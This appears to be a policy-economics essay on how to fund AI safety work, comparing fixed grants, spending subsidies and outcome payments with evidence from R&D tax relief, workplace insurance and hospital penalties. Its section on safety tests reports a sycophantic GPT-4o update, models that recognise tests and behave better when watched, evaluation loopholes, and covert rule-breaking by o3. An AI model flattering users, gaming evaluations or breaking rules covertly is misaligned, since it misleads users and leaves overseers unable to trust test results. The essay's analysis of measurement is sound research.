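The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which chooses its recipients carefully and then mostly does not tie their payments to results. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million as more backers joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies and philanthropists.

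More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. The institute judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the team's ability. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It chose 60, fewer than one in 13 of the original applicants.

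The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and average about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers. Neither the announcement nor the fund's website mentions payment for results or sets out what recipients must report.

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system whose reasoning would be easier for people to inspect. Another project, in Canada, will study how to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never reveal a failure. If it succeeds, it could help funders and insurers put a price on rare accidents. Outcome payments would suit neither project well, since it could take years to learn whether the ideas work.

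The Canadian grants date only from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. The fund's weakness so far is that it offers little prospect of renewal. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the four Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. The institute first said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, but later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that can hope for at most one more year of funding has much less to lose from careless work than an HHMI investigator.

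### Choosing people who care

In the small model, a developer with a fixed grant still supplies only 0.22 of each input. The grant helps only if the funder gives the work to someone who cares more than the developer does about its value to society.

| Share of social value the recipient cares about | Spending *k* and effort *e*, each | Net value | Part of the gap closed | Grant that covers the cost |
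|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, like the developer | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.11 | 44% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 86% | 1.78 |

A grant of 0.44 to a recipient who cares about half the social value achieves more than the best spending subsidy, which costs 0.69. But the funder has to find such a recipient. If half the recipients were no more motivated than the developer, that half would keep most of their money, and the grants would close only 22% of the gap on average.

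Finding motivated people takes a lot of work. Nintil quotes notes by Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over 20 years. Weaver thought written references were rarely frank, so he wanted the foundation's officers to visit scientists in their laboratories and spend years building relationships with people whose judgement they trusted. This is practical for a few dozen researchers, but it favours people the officers' contacts already know.

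### Reaching the work inside developers

The figures above also assume that the recipient can do the same work as the developer. Most recipients of safety grants are outside the companies and cannot make a developer test its own models more carefully. A grant to a university, for example, would not have given OpenAI's preparedness team more time to evaluate GPT-4o.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest how a funder could influence the way a developer organizes its safety work. They find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one person and the hardest to measure to another, so that a bonus for the first job does not draw effort from the second. They also find that the employer should limit competing activities more strictly when performance is hard to measure. A developer could therefore have one team run the routine tests and pay another a fixed salary to investigate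 the results.

A funder could pay those salaries on condition that the developer did not move the investigators to product launches. HHMI similarly requires its investigators to spend 75% of their time on research. An auditor could check what the investigators were assigned to work on, but not how well they did it. The developer would still decide which models they could examine and whether they had a career there after the grant ended. It could also cut its own safety staff once the funder was paying for the investigators.

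### Deciding when to stop

A funder who pays a fixed grant has little basis for ending it. In the exploration example, an honest team that tries the new method has a 27.5% chance of finding nothing in two years, and an idle team also finds nothing. If one team in ten is idle and the funder drops every team that finds nothing in two years, about 70% of the dropped teams will be honest.

HHMI handles this with a lenient first review. In the sample that Azoulay and colleagues studied, HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. Publication records predicted renewal only at the second review. Investigators who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. These rules protect slow projects, but an idle team could collect money for seven years.

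Nintil describes a model that favours the opposite policy of funding many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. But the model takes the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers who expected an early review would stop proposing slow projects, and the funder would never find out what it had missed.

The alternative is to let someone who knows the work judge it, but a government may find that person's judgment hard to defend. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the NIH faces political constraints that HHMI can ignore, and that impersonal decisions about projects are easier to justify to Congress than decisions about people. An official who ended a £1 million grant because the team seemed careless would find the carelessness as hard to prove as would a funder who had tried to require care in the contract.

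## Does subsidised spending turn into safety work?

A funder can subsidise safety spending without judging how careful a team is, but a developer can relabel ordinary spending as safety spending or claim the subsidy for safety work it would have done anyway. The developer may also take less care as its audited spending rises, which would make the new work less valuable than it looks in the accounts.

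Congress has not passed a safety credit, so the best evidence comes from subsidies for research in general.

### Relabelled research in China

China's InnoCom programme lowers a company's tax rate on all its profits once its research spending passes a set share of its sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax returns to estimate how much of the resulting research was real.

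Before 2008, companies had to spend 5% of sales on research to qualify for a 15% tax rate instead of the standard 33%. A reform that year cut the standard rate to 25% and set the threshold at 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Companies also had to pass a special audit and meet quotas for graduate staff and high-tech products. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and research at 2.8% of sales could save about 3 million in tax by spending another 0.6 million on research.

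The tax returns covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, and 8% of them reported any research. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not above the two thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had low tax rates before 2008 and began to cluster only after the reform removed those rates. Anything other than the tax cut is unlikely to have produced this pattern.

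Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the companies far from each threshold and used it to infer what companies near the threshold would have reported without the programme. In 2011 the programme raised reported research spending, as a share of sales, by about 25% among large companies in the affected range, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

Companies relabelled some other spending as research. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and travel. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped suddenly. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Companies showed no sign of understating their sales or shifting other kinds of costs.

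The drop alone can't show the full extent of relabelling, because companies that choose to qualify differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company weighs the cost of real research against its benefits and the risk of getting caught relabelling. They adjusted the model until its simulated companies resembled the large companies in the data. In the fitted model, relabelling makes up 24.2% of reported research on average, from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The subsidy also increases real research, by 16.4% for the median company, and doubling real research would raise productivity by 9%.

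However, the 24.2% is a share of all reported research, including research that companies would have done anyway. Relabelling makes up roughly 70% of the increase in reported research. A typical company that reported 100 units of research would have done about 65 without the programme. The other 35 were about 11 units of additional real research and 24 units of relabelling.

Some companies may really have moved staff from administration to research, or started recording their research properly. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a quarter of the drop in other expenses was genuine, and their results barely changed. The same ambiguity would be more serious for AI safety. A safety subsidy is meant to move people and chips out of capability research, so a fall in reported capability spending and a rise in reported safety spending could mean either success or relabelling. AI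 safety also has no equivalent of productivity data to help tell the two apart.

### Why a threshold can beat a proportional credit

Chen and colleagues also simulated replacing InnoCom with a US-style credit of 20% on research spending above a baseline. If companies never relabelled, the credit would cost 0.15 in lost tax for each unit of extra real research, compared with about 2.5 for InnoCom, which cuts the tax on all of a company's profits.

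But every company that does research could claim the credit, so the tax office would have to spread its audits over many more claims, and relabelling would become less risky. If relabelling reached 24% of reported research under the credit too, the cost would rise to 4.13. The two schemes cost the same when relabelling under the credit is about 14%.

The cost of each unit of extra real research under the credit is

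*τ*[1 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *D*/(*D* − *D*₀)].

Here *τ* is the credit rate after tax, *δ* is the relabelled share of reported research, and *D* and *D*₀ are real research with and without the credit. Relabelling becomes very expensive when the credit adds little real research. If real research rises from 100 to 101, the last fraction is 101, because the government pays for relabelling in proportion to all 101 units but gets only one new unit. The figure of 4.13 implies an increase of about this size.

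Nobody has observed how much Chinese companies would relabel under a credit, so the comparison depends on an assumption. The comparison also matters less for AI. Thresholds do well in the simulation because they let the tax office concentrate on fewer claimants, but so few developers build the most advanced models that the tax office could examine all of their claims closely under either scheme. A developer that fell just short of a threshold would also have a strong reason to relabel other spending to reach it.

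More generous incentives increase relabelling. In the simulations, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10%, with the threshold at 6% of sales, raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. The best spending subsidy in the small model refunded 82% of the cost, so a developer would receive 82 cents for every dollar it relabelled, compared with 25 cents under the proposed US credit.

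### Random checks in the UK

The UK learned how many bad claims it was paying only when it began checking them at random. Its tax office, HMRC, uses the term "error and fraud" for everything from honest mistakes to deliberate abuse. One common error is claiming for spending unrelated to qualifying research.

Britain's tax office had estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of its research tax relief. After random checks on small and medium-sized companies, it put the figure for 2020–21 at 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. About half of the claims broke the rules. A quarter involved no qualifying research, but fewer than 10% showed signs of fraud.

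TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* gives a fraud and error rate of 24.4% for the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. Its closeness to the Chinese figure is a coincidence, since the British figure includes honest mistakes and measures tax relief, not spending. TaxWatch, which investigates tax policy, partly blames advisers who take a percentage of the refund and so have a reason to claim as much as possible.

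Enforcement seems to have helped. BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* reports that the rate of fraud and error across all research reliefs had fallen to 5.9% by 2024–25, or £481 million of £8.2 billion. TaxWatch concluded in *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* (2024) that governments should design tax reliefs to prevent bad claims from the start.

A large AI developer is unlikely to claim for research that never happened, but its claims would be harder to judge. The British inspectors had to decide whether a company had done any research. Inspectors of AI safety spending would usually be sure that it had, but would have to decide what the research was for.

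### What Matrix's credit would buy

Matrix, the imaginary developer with $40 million of safety spending, shows how relabelling and paying for existing work combine. The older studies of the US research credit found that spending rises by about 1% for each 1% fall in its cost. A 25% credit might therefore lead Matrix to report $50 million. If 70% of the increase were relabelling, as in China, the credit would pay for the following:

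| | Reported spending | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Work Matrix would have done anyway | $40 million | $10 million |
| Relabelled spending | $7 million | $1.75 million |
| New safety work | $3 million | $0.75 million |
| Total | $50 million | $12.5 million |

The government would pay more than $4 for each dollar of new safety work, mostly because the credit would also cover work Matrix had already planned. If the credit covered only spending above a fixed baseline of $40 million, it would cost $2.5 million, or 83 cents per new dollar, but 70% of that money would go to relabelled work.

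These figures are only illustrative, because the Chinese programme created different incentives and American auditors might catch more. But they suggest that a funder should fix the baseline before spending much on detecting relabelled invoices.

### When spending replaces care

The small model has so far treated spending and hidden effort as complements, but they could also be substitutes. A team with plenty of computing time may run every experiment it can think of instead of working out which ones matter, or it may rely on an automated test and stop reading the AI's answers.

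To represent this, change the sign of the last term in the formula for social value:

social value = *k* + *e* − 0.5*ke*.

The developer still captures a fifth of the value. Without a subsidy, it chooses spending *k* = 0.2 − 0.1*e* and effort *e* = 0.2 − 0.1*k*, so both are 0.18. The social optimum is 0.67 for each. A subsidy raises spending as before, but now each extra unit of spending lowers effort by 0.1.

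| Share of spending refunded | Spending *k* | Effort *e* | Net value | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 11% |
| 72% | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 79% (the best rate) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 67% |
| Social optimum | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |

A 72% refund brings spending to its optimum but lowers effort to 0.13, a fifth of what it should be. An auditor would see the developer spending the right amount but could not see that its staff had become less careful.

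Even so, the subsidy closes 60% of the gap, compared with at most 33% when spending and effort were complements. If spending can substitute for effort, a lack of effort does less damage, and the funder does best to push spending past 0.67 to make up for it. Outcome payments also lose their cost advantage. Paying the developer a quarter of the measured value closes 62% of the gap at a cost of 0.17, while the subsidy, a 72% refund, closes 60% at a cost of 0.16.

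Effort falls much faster if the same people do both the audited work and the careful work and get tired. Suppose value is just *k* + *e*, but the developer's cost includes an extra 0.5*ke*. The social optimum is still 0.67 for each, but the developer now chooses *e* = 0.2 − 0.5*k* and stops making any effort once spending reaches 0.4. A 70% refund raises spending to 0.67 and reduces effort to zero, but still closes 48% of the gap.

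Spending subsidies do this well only because the model assumes that careless work has substantial value. In the last example, a unit of spending is worth 1 even if nobody takes any care. That may be true of a routine security upgrade, but it is much less plausible for a rushed evaluation like the one OpenAI reportedly gave GPT-4o, because a rushed evaluation could persuade people that an unsafe model is safe. The case for a spending subsidy depends heavily on which kinds of safety work remain useful when people do them carelessly, and nobody has measured this.

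### How easy AI work is to relabel

Methods that make models obey people also tend to make them more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method soon became standard in building commercial chatbots.

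A developer could honestly have claimed a safety credit for that work. If a method makes models safer, the public benefits whatever the developer's motive. But developers had strong commercial reasons to use this method, so a credit would mostly have paid them for work they would have done anyway.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Safety research is harder to tell from capability research, and legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. In Gan's simulations, a regulator loses little by fixing how much computing goes to safety before it knows how well safety research works, except when safety work also advances capabilities.

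The overlap between safety work and commercially useful work varies by type. Customers will pay for protection against hackers and for a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting their files. Few would pay extra for research into whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, although the developer may also learn something commercially useful from it.

### What developers disclose

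Anthropic has published one of the few figures for safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally.

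This is more informative than OpenAI's 20% pledge because Anthropic specified the period and how it treated borderline work. But the treatment of borderline work could greatly change the result. Suppose another 10% of research computing served both purposes equally. Anthropic's rule would exclude it and give a safety share of 6%, while counting it as safety work would give 16% for the same experiments. Anthropic chose the stricter rule when no subsidy depended on the result.

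Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If a developer that size relabelled 1% of this spending as safety work, it would add $400 million to its qualifying spending and collect $100 million from a 25% credit. Arbel replies that nobody would build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy, but this is less convincing at such a scale, because $100 million, though small next to the computing bill, would pay for a large accounting effort.

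Accounts of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public give no separate figure for safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a single total of $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists the company's cash, revenue and computing contracts, but no safety budget. The filing, as quoted by Gan, describes Anthropic's computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. A safety budget would therefore depend partly on how the company chose to divide the pool.

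Better figures may become available. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes using the division of computing as a public measure of AI development, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want developers to log every computing job, and suggest where to draw the line between capability research and other research. They think strong audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if developers tried hard to cheat.

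That error might be acceptable for verifying a slowdown in capability research, but it could be far too large for a safety credit. If it were 6% of all research computing, it would be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

### How supporters of subsidies can reply

Supporters can narrow the definition of safety work. A credit limited to research with few paying customers, such as tests for deception, would exclude most of what developers would do anyway and leave them less ordinary work to relabel as safety. It would also exclude some of the most useful methods, including any future equivalent of learning from human feedback. Tax officials would have to keep revising the list of qualifying research as some of it turned into products, and developers might move good researchers to worse projects that qualified.

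Requiring publication, as the proposed US credit does, makes it harder to claim a subsidy for routine engineering, because other researchers can see whether a paper contains anything new. But a paper does not show what the work cost. A developer could do $1 million of genuine research, publish it and book $5 million of computing to the project. To catch this, an auditor would have to match the experiments in the paper with the computing logs.

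The best reply is that the benefits to others can justify a lot of waste. Chen and colleagues estimate that without these spillovers InnoCom would lower welfare by 0.14%, mainly because of the costs of certification and relabelling. It would break even if doubling research at every company that does any made each company 6.9% more productive through what it learned from the others. Other studies put this effect at about 20%, which would turn the loss into a gain of 0.27%.

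The same reasoning applies to Matrix. The $12.5 million is a transfer from taxpayers to the company, but suppose that raising each dollar of tax costs the economy 30 cents in lost activity, or $3.75 million in all. The $3 million of new work would then have to be worth $6.75 million to society, or $2.25 per dollar spent. With a fixed baseline, it would only have to be worth $1.25 per dollar.

If Matrix captures a fifth of the value of its safety work, as in the small model, it will stop adding work when the next dollar spent is worth $3.75 to society, so either version of the credit is worthwhile. If it captures half, it will stop at $1.50, and only the fixed-baseline version is worthwhile.

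If spillovers are large, a subsidy can therefore be worthwhile even when a good deal of it goes to relabelled work or work that developers were already doing. Large spillovers do much less to justify subsidising careless work, because other developers learn little from a badly run experiment and may be misled by it.

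## Can safety results be measured well enough to pay on?

An outcome payment rewards careful work over careless work only if the funder can measure the difference. In the small model, outcome payments reached the social optimum because the funder measured social value perfectly. Developers can game real measures by improving the measured result without making their AI models safer. For example, a developer might train an AI model on questions that resemble a safety test.

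### How much a distorted measure costs

Suppose a developer can put effort into several activities, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. A unit of the first activity adds *f*₁ to social value and *g*₁ to the measured result, and the others have weights of their own:

value = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + …

measure = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ + …

cost = (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)/2.

The funder pays *b* for each unit of the measure. The developer increases each activity until another unit costs as much as it earns, so *a*₁ = *bg*₁, *a*₂ = *bg*₂ and so on. The funder can change the total effort by changing *b*, but how the developer divides that effort depends only on the measure.

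Write *f*·*g* for *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂ + …, and |*g*|² for *g*₁² + *g*₂² + …. Value minus cost is then

*b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2,

which is highest when

*b* = (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|².

At that rate, the net value is (*f*·*g*)²/(2|*g*|²). A funder that could pay for value itself would get |*f*|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible gain that the measure captures:

(*f*·*g*)²/(|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos²θ.

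Here θ is the angle between *f* and *g* when both are drawn as arrows. The share is 100% if the arrows point the same way and zero if they are at right angles.

The accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie derived the payment rate in 1994 in a model that also includes risk. The economist George Baker later used the cosine to describe how distorted a measure is, and analysed measures by their distortion and risk in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Budde showed in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) that the square of the cosine gives the share of the gain.

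If only real safety work has value, *f* is (1, 0). The result then depends on how much the measure counts gaming.

| Weight of gaming, compared with real work | Best payment rate | Real work | Gaming | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Double | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |

These shares assume that the funder knows about the gaming and lowers the payment to allow for it. If the funder overlooks gaming that counts as much as real work and pays the full rate of 1, the developer does one unit of each. The real work is worth 1 and the two activities together cost 1, so the whole gain disappears.

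Extra ways to game the measure reduce the funder's share of the possible gain further. With three, each counting as much as real work, the share falls to a quarter. A measure that omits valuable work can do as much damage as one that counts gaming. If two kinds of work are equally valuable and the measure covers only one, the funder again gets half of the possible gain.

Gaming can also do harm, since a model that passes a test it should have failed may reach more users. If each unit of gaming does half as much harm as a unit of real work does good, and the measure counts both equally, the best payment captures only an eighth of the gain. If a unit of gaming does as much harm as a unit of real work does good, the funder should pay nothing.

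The formula assumes that gaming makes real work neither easier nor harder. In one of Budde's examples, each activity makes the other easier, and a measure that counts both equally captures three quarters of the gain instead of half. Reversing the sign of that effect, so that the activities compete for the same people, lowers the share to a third.

Luck matters too if the developer dislikes risk. Budde multiplies the squared cosine by

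1/(1 + *r*σ²/|*g*|²),

where *r* is the developer's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. A distorted but precise measure can therefore be better than an accurate but noisy one. This is roughly the choice between safety tests, which a developer can game, and records of rare accidents.

### Gaming in the small model

The small model can include gaming as a third activity, *h*, which costs the developer *h*²/2 and has no social value. The funder pays a share of measured value, and each unit of gaming raises that measured value by 1, 2 or 3.

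| Measured value of a unit of gaming | Best share to pay | Net value | Part of the gap closed | Net value if the funder still pays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.70 | 81% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 53% | 1.08 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.71 | 19% | −0.88 |

The best spending subsidy closed 33% of the gap. An outcome payment beats it until a unit of gaming adds a little over 2 to measured value, so a measure can be quite bad and still be worth using. But the funder has to know how bad it is. If a unit of gaming adds 3 and the funder pays as though there were no gaming, society would be better off without the scheme.

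### Insurance premiums and workplace injuries

In much of North America, an employer's premium for insuring its workers against injury depends on its past claims. This practice, called experience rating, is an outcome payment for workplace safety. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found moderate evidence from six studies that injuries become less frequent after insurers introduce it. Seven studies gave moderate evidence that linking premiums more closely to claims makes injuries less frequent and less severe.

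In California, experience rating starts only when an employer's premium passes a threshold, which was about $8,000 a year. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) compared small employers that had just become subject to it with similar ones that had not. By the third year, the newly rated employers' claim costs were 8 to 16% lower, depending on the statistical method. WorkCompCentral, a trade news service, gives a reduction of 6 to 9% for the study that California's workers' compensation commission ordered from the research organisation RAND.

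Neuhauser and colleagues concluded that workplaces had become safer. If employers had only been hiding claims, they would have hidden the small ones, raising the average cost of the rest, but that average did not change. This is fairly good evidence, although employers had plenty of reason to hide small claims. A single $3,700 claim could raise premiums by $12,000 over three years for an employer at the threshold, so the employer could save $8,300 by quietly paying the injured worker's costs itself.

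Evidence from Canada is less reassuring. British Columbia introduced experience rating in 1986. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) found fewer claims for short absences and for injuries that needed only medical care, but no effect on costs for most types of claim. The drop in claims could reflect fewer injuries or less reporting, because minor injuries may be the easiest to prevent and are also the easiest to leave unreported.

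The Institute for Work & Health (2021), a Canadian research organisation, looked for hidden claims directly by helping to survey 699 people in British Columbia who said they had suffered a work-related injury or illness in the previous three years. Employers had suppressed claims in an estimated 3.7 to 13% of cases, with the lower end more likely. Among people who had lost at least two days of work, 54% had not claimed for lost wages, mostly because they did not know they could or thought it was not worth the effort. Only 14% of those who did not claim mentioned pressure from employers or colleagues, or fear of getting into trouble.

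Suppression was much more common among employers that paid bonuses for accident-free workplaces. Of the employers that workers described as suppressing claims, 41% paid such bonuses, compared with 6% of the others. If 13% of the employers suppressed claims, these figures imply that about half of those with bonuses did so, compared with about 9% of those without. The bonuses may not have caused all of the difference, because employers with many injuries may be more likely to offer them.

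Employers can also change how serious an injury looks. Ontario firms with more money at stake had fewer claims that involved time off work but more that didn't, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C.* (2016). They also had more permanent impairments that supposedly involved no time off, and more claims that reopened after the employer's financial responsibility had ended. Preventing injuries would not obviously produce this pattern.

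The studies suggest that experience rating prevents some injuries but also causes others to be hidden. Workplace injuries are also a favourable case for paying on outcomes, because the injured worker usually knows about the injury and can gain by reporting it. When an AI model nearly causes an accident inside a laboratory, there may be no victim with a reason to report it.

### Grants for workplace safety

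Paying for safety equipment or management does not give an employer the same reason to hide injuries. Italy's national accident insurer, INAIL, runs a large scheme of this kind for small firms, known as ISI. *The problem of attrition in impact evaluation* (Ragazzi, Falavigna and colleagues, 2023) describes grants of up to 65% of a project's cost, capped at €130,000. INAIL checks the plans before approving them and the finished project before paying.

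Firms that meet the criteria apply online on a "click day", and INAIL accepts them in order of arrival until the money runs out. Success depends largely on luck, so the rejected firms would make a good control group if all the selected firms completed the process. About 40% of them never do, and these firms are financially weaker on average, which makes the comparison unreliable.

Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella (2025), in *Evaluating incentives for investments to enhance occupational safety and health*, studied risk management system grants, which pay for consultants and certification. They followed 7,801 local units of firms that had applied between 2012 and 2016, of which 1,202 received a grant. To allow for firms dropping out, they used selection on click day to estimate the grant's effect.

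In the main estimate, the grants reduced severe accidents per employee by about 27%, but had no detectable effect on the number of severe accidents. This could happen if funded firms hired more staff. Adding financial data, which were available for fewer firms, lowered the estimated reduction to 21% and made it less certain. Earlier estimates with another method were not robust. Some firms may also have wanted certification mainly to compete for public contracts.

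Ohio's state insurer, which gives employers matching grants for safety equipment, seems to have had much better results. In a 2014 study of 468 employers, Steven Wurzelbacher and colleagues found that claims fell by 66% among the workers the equipment was meant to protect. However, they compared the same workers before and after the grant. Employers often buy safety equipment after an unusually bad run of injuries, so claims would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

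The same problem affects studies of premiums. WCIRB, the insurance industry's rating bureau, reported that claims later fell more at California employers whose claims had moved them from a discount to a surcharge than at other rated employers. Some of these employers had probably just been unlucky before the surcharge, and their claims would have fallen anyway.

None of this shows that grants prevent more injuries than premiums do. The advantage of grants is that claims remain a more reliable measure of whether the scheme works, because the grant does not depend on them. But with a handful of AI developers instead of thousands of small firms, a funder could not detect an effect of 20 or 30% on rare accidents under either scheme.

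### Penalties for hospitals

In October 2012, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals whose patients returned too often within 30 days of discharge. The maximum penalty was initially 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and later rose to 3%. The penalties first applied to patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia.

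In a 2016 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues found that the hospital readmission rate for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while the rate for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. They found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by keeping returning patients under observation without formally readmitting them.

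But Medicare adjusts each hospital's readmission rate for how sick its patients are, based partly on the diagnoses the hospital records. At about the time Congress created the penalties, a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. Patients looked sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions looked like better care. Christopher Ody and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that allowing for this change removed 48% of the apparent improvement for the targeted conditions. After they also allowed for those conditions' higher starting rates, they could not distinguish the remaining improvement from that in their control groups.

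This could happen without any hospital cheating, since the new standard applied to all of them. But a similar problem could arise if AI safety results were adjusted for how difficult or dangerous a developer's work is. The adjustment would rely on information from the developer, and an error in it can look just like an improvement in safety.

Penalties can also miss an important result. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found in 2018 that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among heart failure and pneumonia patients after the programme began, though they could not show that it caused the rise. Other researchers have found no such link. A hospital that turned away a returning patient who needed a bed would improve its readmission rate, so a funder would want to track deaths as well.

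Medicare had tried a different penalty in October 2008, when it stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections that patients caught during their stay. Grace Lee and colleagues examined its effect in 2012, using infection records from 398 hospitals. The records came from a surveillance system that did not determine payments, so hospitals had less reason to distort them. The targeted infections were already becoming rarer, and the policy did not measurably change the trend.

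### What AI safety tests predict

AI safety tests are easier to run than hospital studies, but it is less clear what they predict. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

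A funder who paid based on those test results would have rewarded the release. The testers' unease turned out to be the better evidence, but a funder would struggle to write that kind of judgement into a contract.

Models can also recognise tests, and if a model behaves better when it does, its score overstates how safe it will be with users. This can happen without the developer intending it, because rewarding good behaviour in training can teach a model to behave well only in situations that look like training or testing. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

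In a 2025 study, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule it had been given. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. A funder that paid for the reduction would not know how much of it to expect in ordinary use.

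Some safety tests mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with the models' capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Paying on such a score would reward a developer for building a bigger model.

A related mistake is to choose a measure because it has tracked safety in the past. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) points out that a measure can be highly correlated with value because the same outside events affect both. For example, a company's earnings and share price both fall in a recession, yet paying managers for this year's earnings can lead them to neglect the company's future. A funder needs to know what developers will do to raise a score once money depends on it, and correlations from when little money depended on the score are poor evidence of that.

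If a model helps a tester carry out a dangerous task, the test shows that it can, even if it behaves differently elsewhere. A failed safety test is therefore better evidence than a passed one, so tests are more useful for blocking a release than for calculating a bonus.

### Counting incidents

Counting incidents in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but somebody has to notice and report them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives 233 reported AI incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more attention from journalists. Bengio and colleagues note that criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe they are.

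For a single developer, better safety work can raise the number of incidents it reports. Suppose its models cause 100 incidents a year, and it detects and reports 20 of them. It then improves its monitoring and fixes some of the causes. Incidents fall to 60, but it now detects and reports 48 of them. At $1 million for each reported incident, its bill rises from $20 million to $48 million even though it became much safer. It would have paid less if it had left its monitoring alone.

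Charging for close calls, which looked like a promising way round limited liability, has the same weakness. A funder could charge much more for a hidden incident than for a reported one. If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in ten, the charge for hiding would have to be more than ten times as large. The larger charge works best for incidents that leave traces outside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. For incidents that stay inside, a funder may learn more from protected reporting schemes, which don't charge for reported incidents.

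A count of incidents also has to allow for how much people use a model. A developer with 500 million users will have more incidents than one with 5 million, even if the larger developer is more careful. Dividing by the number of users would give someone who has a casual chat the same weight as someone who has an AI agent work unsupervised for a week.

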